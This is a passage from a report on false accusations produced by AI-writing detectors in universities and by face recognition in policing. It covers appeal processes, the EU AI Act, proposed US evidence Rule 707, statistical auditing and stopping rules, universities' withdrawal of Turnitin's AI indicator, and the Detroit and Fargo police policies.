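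Even when the university bears the burden of proof, the accused student is less protected than it appears, because in practice a panel that has seen a high detector score expects the student to rebut it. Nobody can prove directly that they did not use a chatbot, so students usually offer drafts instead. But some honest writers keep no drafts, and dishonest ones can have a chatbot write them. If 70% of honest students and 40% of those who used AI can supply drafts, having none only doubles the odds of guilt, and supplying them cuts the odds by a little under half. A panel that treats missing drafts as a confession is making a serious mistake. Detailed version histories that show hours of ordinary writing deserve more weight, though software can fake those too.

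Human review is supposed to catch the detector's mistakes, but reviewers may simply go along with its score. At Adelphi the professor relied on Turnitin, the officer's notice relied on the professor, and the appeal went back to the officer. One remedy is to have reviewers read the essay alongside the drafts, the student's earlier work and the student's explanation, and write down a provisional view before seeing the score. Including some essays that the detector had not flagged would keep reviewers from assuming that every essay is suspect.

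Most students can't afford to go to court. Newby's family spent a six-figure sum on legal costs, according to Newsday, to overturn a finding whose immediate penalty was a workshop. Plagiarism Today notes that American courts have historically been reluctant to overturn universities' decisions about academic integrity. Many families who spent as much would therefore probably lose.

Suing can also make the accusation more widely known. A University of Michigan student sued in February 2026 after the university put her on disciplinary probation over alleged AI use in course papers and made her write a 1,000-word reflective essay. She has anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder, and alleges that disability-related traits in her writing could be mistaken for AI. Reason reports that in July a federal judge refused to let her sue under a pseudonym, despite her concern that the allegation would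 damage her career as a physician. The judge has not ruled on whether the university treated her fairly.

The OIA is free for students, which makes it a much better model for most cases, although it can only review how a university reached its decision and usually sends the case back to the university. An internal appeal that works, like the one in Houston, is the cheapest protection.

### European law in December 2026

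The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" uses, listed in an annex that includes some uses in education and biometrics. Those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists education and biometrics among the stand-alone uses affected.

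When the duties start, the makers of a high-risk system will have to design it so that people can oversee it, understand its limits and override it. The Act specifically mentions the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the European Commission's draft guidelines treat human involvement as a condition of compliance, so an institution cannot escape the high-risk category by having a person take the final decision.

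It is less clear that an essay detector is high-risk. The annex covers systems intended to detect prohibited behaviour by students during tests, and a take-home essay may not count as a test. It also covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes, but a vendor could argue that a detector only does preparatory work for a human assessment, and the Act exempts such work in some circumstances. The Commission published its draft guidelines on these categories on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026).

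The rules for face searches are more definite. For remote biometric identification, the Act will require at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can exempt police. The requirement adds little unless one of the two checks something other than the face. The Act also bars police from making a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a search of recorded images, but the word "solely" leaves the same gap as in the Jacksonville Beach policy.

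Some parts of the Act already apply. Organisations that use AI, including universities that use detectors, must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, whether or not the system is high-risk. Teaching lecturers about the prosecutor's fallacy would be a good start. The Act also prohibits building face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet, which is how Clearview AI built the database that produced Lipps's name.

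The Act gives an accused student little that resembles a hearing. It does give people a right to an explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision that seriously affects them, but a student may be unable to use that right before December 2027, or at all if detectors do not count as high-risk. The rights to see the evidence, answer it and appeal come from national law and the university's own rules.

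### The proposed US rule on AI evidence

American federal courts have no special rule for AI evidence. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires an expert's opinion to come from reliable methods, reliably applied. It does not clearly cover AI output that a party presents without an expert, for example through an employee who ran a face search but does not know how the software works. The committee that drafts the rules proposed a new Rule 707 to cover such output and published it for comment in August 2025.

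Some commentators thought there was no problem yet to solve, but the ACLU and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already using AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) revised the draft in May. Under the revised draft, whoever offers the evidence would ordinarily have to call an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, and would have to notify the other side in advance. In exceptional circumstances, other proof could replace the expert, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate.

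The committee's explanatory note lists what a judge should usually consider:

- whether the training data represent the population involved in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case
- what records the system keeps, and whether others can reproduce its output
- whether independent evaluators have tested it
- whether the other side has received enough information about how it works

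A university panel could adopt this list tomorrow. It would have exposed the weakness of the Blaze's gait analysis at once.

The rule may never take effect. In May the committee decided not to publish the revised draft and to consult technical experts in the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years away. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, from a group that represents companies and defence lawyers, describes an October symposium on whether the rule is necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

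Even if the rule passed, it would govern evidence at federal trials, but the wrongful arrests that followed face searches did most of their harm long before trial. The federal rules of evidence do not apply when a judge issues an arrest warrant or decides on bail. In Angela Lipps's case, prosecutors dropped the charges before any court had to decide whether the face match was admissible.

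## Auditing the system and deciding when to stop using it

A judge or a university panel can ask whether anyone has tested the system behind an accusation, but any test may be out of date because vendors change their software and people change how they write. An institution therefore has to keep testing a system while using it. It also needs better records than those Australian Catholic University (ACU) released about its cases in 2024.

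### ACU's figures for 2024

Bergin reports that internal documents seen by the ABC recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct at ACU that year, about 90% of them related to AI. Broadley, the deputy vice-chancellor, called those figures "substantially overstated" but gave no totals. She said the university dismissed around a quarter of all referrals and about half of the confirmed breaches involved AI.

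The two accounts are hard to reconcile. If 90 of every 100 referrals were about AI and the university dismissed 25, at least 65 of the remaining 75 were about AI, which is 87% rather than half. Many referrals may still have been open or have ended in a finding of a different offence, or the internal count may be wrong. Either way, an outsider can't work out how many students accused over AI were innocent, and Broadley would not comment on that number.

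The evidence of delays is clearer. ACU took six months to clear Madeleine, a nursing student. Her transcript showed "results withheld" while she applied for graduate jobs, and she believes this was one reason she missed out on one. The university told another student that 10 weeks was well within the time allowed to issue an infringement. Broadley acknowledged that investigations had not always been timely, and said they had since improved.

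ACU switched off Turnitin's AI indicator on 17 March 2025, at first as a pilot. Bergin reports that the university had found the tool ineffective, and that internal documents show it knew of problems for more than a year before it acted.

### What to record

These records would have answered most of the questions that ACU's figures leave open.

| Record | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|
| Every flag, with its score, the threshold and the software version | Whether an update changed how many people the system flags |
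| The action that followed and the other evidence behind it | Whether staff act on flags alone |
| The outcome, with a reason for each reversal | Whether the institution dropped the case because the person was innocent, the evidence was thin or the procedure was wrong |
| Dates of submission, notice and decision | How long people wait, including the time before they know of the suspicion |
| Course, first language and disability, if the person agrees to share them | Whether flags, reversals and delays fall more heavily on some groups |

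Audit records can easily leave out the date the work was submitted. In *The Algorithm on Trial*, an article in the University of Melbourne's student magazine, Farrago, a student describes being accused four months after handing in an essay. The university dropped the case a week after the hearing, so records that started with the notice would have missed most of the delay.

Flags alone cannot show whether a system is getting worse. For example, Pangram flagged 14.9% of the 2023–2025 research abstracts that Karr and colleagues tested, but some of the writers may have used AI. A higher flag rate among second-language writers is ambiguous for the same reason.

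### Why successful appeals do not measure false positives

Universities know how many appeals succeed, but that figure is not an error rate. The two universities in this invented example have identical appeal records.

| | University A | University B |
|---|---|---|
| Students found responsible | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Innocent students among them | 100 | 400 |
| Appeals by innocent students (successful) | 40 (30) | 40 (30) |
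| Appeals by guilty students (successful) | 90 (30) | 90 (30) |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 46% | 46% |
| Share of findings that are wrong | 10% | 40% |

University B makes four times as many wrong findings, but only a tenth of the students it wrongly finds guilty appeal. Perhaps its deadline is short, or the usual penalty is a workshop that most students would rather attend than appeal. Guilty students can also win appeals, for example because the university broke its own rules.

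In *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, Davis (2026) told instructors at Washington State University that 33% of hearing board cases there about AI between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the accuser had offered no evidence apart from a detector's result. Some of those students had probably used AI, and some of the other 67% may have been innocent, but the figure shows that many instructors ignored the university's rule against relying on a detector alone.

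### Testing with known human essays

The pre-ChatGPT essays that a university collected to test its detector before launch can serve as a permanent test bank. By the rule of three, 3,000 of them without a flag show with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 0.1%. A university that wants to allow for a few errors needs a larger bank:

| Flags in the test | Essays needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
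|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,740 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7,750 |

A good detector can fail the smallest test, which allows no flags in 3,000 essays. A detector that wrongly flags 0.05% of human-written essays, half the limit, has a 22% chance of passing. At a rate of 0.01%, the chance is 74%, and it rises to 92% if the test uses 4,740 essays and allows one flag. The university has to choose the number of essays beforehand, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds if it keeps adding essays until the result looks good.

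The bank is most useful after an update, when a university can rerun the same essays the next day and compare the flags. One such update is Turnitin's feature to catch text that "AI bypassers" have altered, which Turnitin states it trained and tested in English only. THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023) reports that Turnitin ran 800,000 pre-ChatGPT papers through its detector in 2023, and that one of its executives acknowledged that real-world use was giving different results from its laboratory tests. A sample that large is ample for estimating an average, but it is little help in predicting how the detector will perform on one university's nursing reports.

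Rerunning the bank of old essays tests only the software. To test the staff too, an auditor can slip some of those essays into normal marking under invented names, with a false flag attached to each. If lecturers refer 12 of 40 for misconduct, human review is clearing only 70% of false positives. The auditor must stop each case before it leaves the trial and leave out essays that the plagiarism checker already holds, since a perfect match would reveal that they aren't new.

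*Education and Training Assessment and Artificial Intelligence* describes how researchers at the University of Reading added ChatGPT's exam answers to academics' ordinary marking. The markers almost never flagged these answers and gave them grades as good as or better than the students'.

### Reviewing cases that the system did not flag

Old essays can't show how much AI writing the detector misses. Isley and colleagues could not estimate this for their applicants, because they did not know who had used AI. A university can get a rough figure by drawing essays at random from those the detector did not flag and asking the writers about them.

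Suppose the detector passes 9,500 essays, and reviewers check 300 of them and judge six to be AI-written. This suggests that AI wrote about 2% of the passed essays, or 190, with a range of roughly 90 to 410. But if the reviewers wrongly judge even 2% of honest essays to be AI-written, all six judgments could be mistakes. The university should promise students that nothing from this review will lead to a penalty, because it would otherwise be accusing people whom nobody had reason to suspect.

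The review can also measure how many honest students keep no drafts, so that panels need not guess how much missing drafts should count.

### A stopping rule

ACU took more than a year to act on problems it knew about. An institution can avoid such a delay by deciding in advance which results will make it stop using a system. For a failing mark, the earlier example allowed a false positive rate of at most 0.89%. In a test on 3,000 essays known to be human, the university could keep the detector only if it flagged 17 or fewer, because the true rate could then reasonably be as high as 0.85%. If the detector flagged more, the university would suspend it until somebody found the cause. The university should also stop using the detector if the vendor updates the software and nobody retests it, or if records show that lecturers keep referring students on a score alone.

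### Universities that withdrew their detectors

Few universities seem to have worked this way. Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's detector in August 2023, citing false positives, bias against non-native writers, privacy concerns and Turnitin's failure to explain how the detector worked. Turnitin had turned the feature on with less than 24 hours' notice. The University of Waterloo's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) cites unreliability, bias and the cost in US dollars. Waterloo staff had tested the tool and found that it labelled more than one human-written text 100% AI.

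Curtin University's *Update on Turnitin AI-Detection Tool* (2025) explains the tool's withdrawal from 1 January 2026 as a way of "fostering trust and clarity" and does not mention errors. In South Africa, the universities of Cape Town, Stellenbosch and the Free State all cited concerns about reliability, according to ITWeb.

Davis gave Washington State's instructors three reasons in February 2026. Turnitin had analysed 148,547 pieces of work in one term, so even a 1% false positive rate would mean about 1,485 false flags. False accusations were distressing students. Students also could not see the report before their instructor did.

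None of the notices from Vanderbilt, Waterloo, Curtin and Washington State gives a false positive rate measured on the university's own students. Their decisions to stop using AI detectors may still have been right, because a university that hasn't measured the rate can't defend a penalty based on a detector's score. Waterloo also stated that no product on the market could identify AI text effectively. The later tests of Pangram and GPTZero contradict that, at least for text written entirely by AI.

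Other universities are dropping Turnitin's AI detector for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In its *Announcement of moving away from Turnitin*, the University of Southampton objects to the company's plan to train AI on students' work, which Turnitin has postponed but not abandoned. *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts as Concerns Mount* (Luckhurst, 2026) reports that Newcastle and Westminster have also decided not to renew. All three are giving up Turnitin's plagiarism checker as well. Arcadia University lost its detector in June 2026 because of new contract terms, according to its *Turnitin AI Writing Detection* (2026). The number of universities that drop a detector is therefore poor evidence of how often detectors are wrong.

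### Universities that kept them

Melbourne still uses Turnitin's detector. Gregor Kennedy, a deputy vice-chancellor, told Farrago that it is meant to pick out work for further review, and that its report alone is not enough to support an allegation. For the student who waited four months, the other evidence was inconsistent referencing. That formally met the requirement, but referencing mistakes are common in honest essays. The hearing lasted about five minutes, and the student recalled being told that staff knew how unreliable the technology was.

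A Melbourne tutor said that tutors are paid for 30 minutes per essay and that a proper investigation takes about two hours. A rule that requires further evidence will produce weak evidence if nobody has time to look for anything better.

Some of Washington State's faculty wanted to keep their detector for a similar purpose. In *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*, a post on a faculty forum, they argued that the detector had prompted them to compare essays with students' earlier work, and that the university was withdrawing the tool over a misuse it had already banned. They also asked what would replace it, particularly in writing-heavy online courses. The reply acknowledged that they needed more tools but named none. Their use of the detector was reasonable, but judging by the 33% figure, many of their colleagues seem not to have used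 it that way.

### Detroit's and Fargo's new rules

Police forces have mostly kept face recognition and changed the rules for using it. Detroit did so under a settlement with Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested for shoplifting. The city also agreed to pay him $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*). Fargo changed its policy after the Lipps case. The table compares the ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) with the Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026).

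| | Detroit | Fargo |
|---|---|---|
| Lineup after a match | Only if independent evidence links the suspect to the crime | No rule |
| Grounds for arrest | A match plus a lineup is never enough | A match alone is never enough |
| Approval | Two supervisors before a warrant request | One supervisor before the case goes to a prosecutor |
| Audit | All warrants since 2017 that relied on a match | Monthly review of searches and case outcomes |
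| Enforcement | A federal court, for four years | The department itself |

Detroit's rules are stronger because they address tainted lineups. Its search forms also record how many other photographs of the suspect were in the database but did not come up as a match. If the database holds six pictures of a man and the search returns only one, the match may be due more to that picture's lighting or angle than to his face.

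Detroit's audit covers cases even if nobody has complained. If the only evidence was a facial recognition match, with or without a lineup, the police must tell the prosecutor, who can tell the defence. Universities could do the same with old findings based on a detector score, but Vanderbilt, Waterloo, Curtin and Washington State do not offer this in their notices.

The checks in Fargo's policy are more useful. Officers must document what else supports an identification, such as phone data or bank records, which would have cleared Lipps. They must also submit every image from an incident, which addresses the original mistake of searching with only the photograph on a fake card. Fargo's chief stressed the ban on using other police forces' software, but that does not address the mistake, because a search of a state database would have used the same wrong photograph.

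*Fargo Police Chief Dave Zibolski gives update on Angela Lipps investigation* (KFGO, 2026) reports that Fargo also plans to have the county jail notify the city's detectives when it books someone on a Fargo warrant. Lipps spent her first 108 days in a Tennessee jail, so a notice from the county jail could have shortened only the last 55. The monthly audit also has a gap, because a record that prosecutors dropped a case looks the same whether the person was innocent or was guilty but there was too little evidence. In *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026), Lipps's lawyer said they had asked the authorities to state that she had no part in the fraud and had not received that statement.

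Milwaukee's police chief banned facial recognition in February 2026, a day after the city's oversight commission learned that officers were still using it while the department drafted its rules, according to Route Fifty's *Public outcry over facial recognition technology leads Milwaukee police to ban it* (2026).

### How well people judge without a detector

Lecturers go on suspecting students after a university withdraws a detector. Months after ACU dropped Turnitin's tool, Bergin found students still complaining online about accusations, including one who had apparently been accused of using AI to invent a patient's heart rate.

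*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell AI content from human work. In 17 of them, the researchers concluded that people could not reliably beat chance. Trainee teachers judging school essays were right 49.9% of the time. In a separate study, *Can educators distinguish between medical student and generative AI‐authored reflections?*, 28 medical educators correctly identified the author of 2.7 out of four texts on average, while guessing would average two.

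The table compares one study from that review, of 63 university lecturers, with an experiment from *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) in which paid readers judged magazine and newspaper articles.

| Readers | AI texts they caught | Human texts they wrongly called AI |
|---|---|---|
| 63 lecturers, academic writing | 57% | 36% |
| Four people who rarely or never write with AI | 57% | 52% |
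| Five people who often write with AI, judging alone | 93% | 3–4% |
| Majority vote of those five, 300 articles | 99% | 0 of 150 |

If AI wrote 10% of essays and a lecturer with the first row's error rates accused every student they suspected, 85% of the accusations would be false. Real lecturers accuse far fewer people. The studies forced readers to choose an answer for every text, whereas the markers at Reading, who had no reason to look for AI, flagged almost nothing. Withdrawing a detector may therefore lead to fewer but less reliable accusations.

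The inexperienced readers in Russell and colleagues' experiment rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average. They tended to treat unusual words and a neutral tone as signs of AI, and a student who writes formal English as a second language may use both.

Practice with AI writing clearly helps people recognise it, but relying on a single experienced reader is still risky. One of the five readers in the study wrongly called 30% of the human articles in one batch AI-written. Their majority vote made no such mistakes on 150 human articles, although its true false-accusation rate could still be as high as 2%. The articles were professional journalism and the AI models date from 2024, so lecturers may do worse on student essays and text from newer models. At about $2 per reader for each text, a panel of five is too expensive for every essay but affordable for a disputed one.

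### What can replace a detector

Many universities now focus on assessment instead. The University of Sydney divides its assessments into secure ones, which staff supervise, and open ones, where students may use AI. Danny Liu, who helped design the system, told Bergin that the aim is to verify whether students are learning, not whether they are cheating. Students who sit a supervised exam don't need drafts to prove they wrote their answers.

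Melbourne is also moving towards oral exams and supervised tasks, but the tutor who spoke to Farrago defended the essay as a way of teaching students to think and build an argument. Supervision is hard to arrange in online courses like those at Washington State. In those courses, a flag from a detector with a measured error rate is probably a better reason to reread an essay than a lecturer's hunch, but the university would still need to pay for the two hours that a proper review takes.
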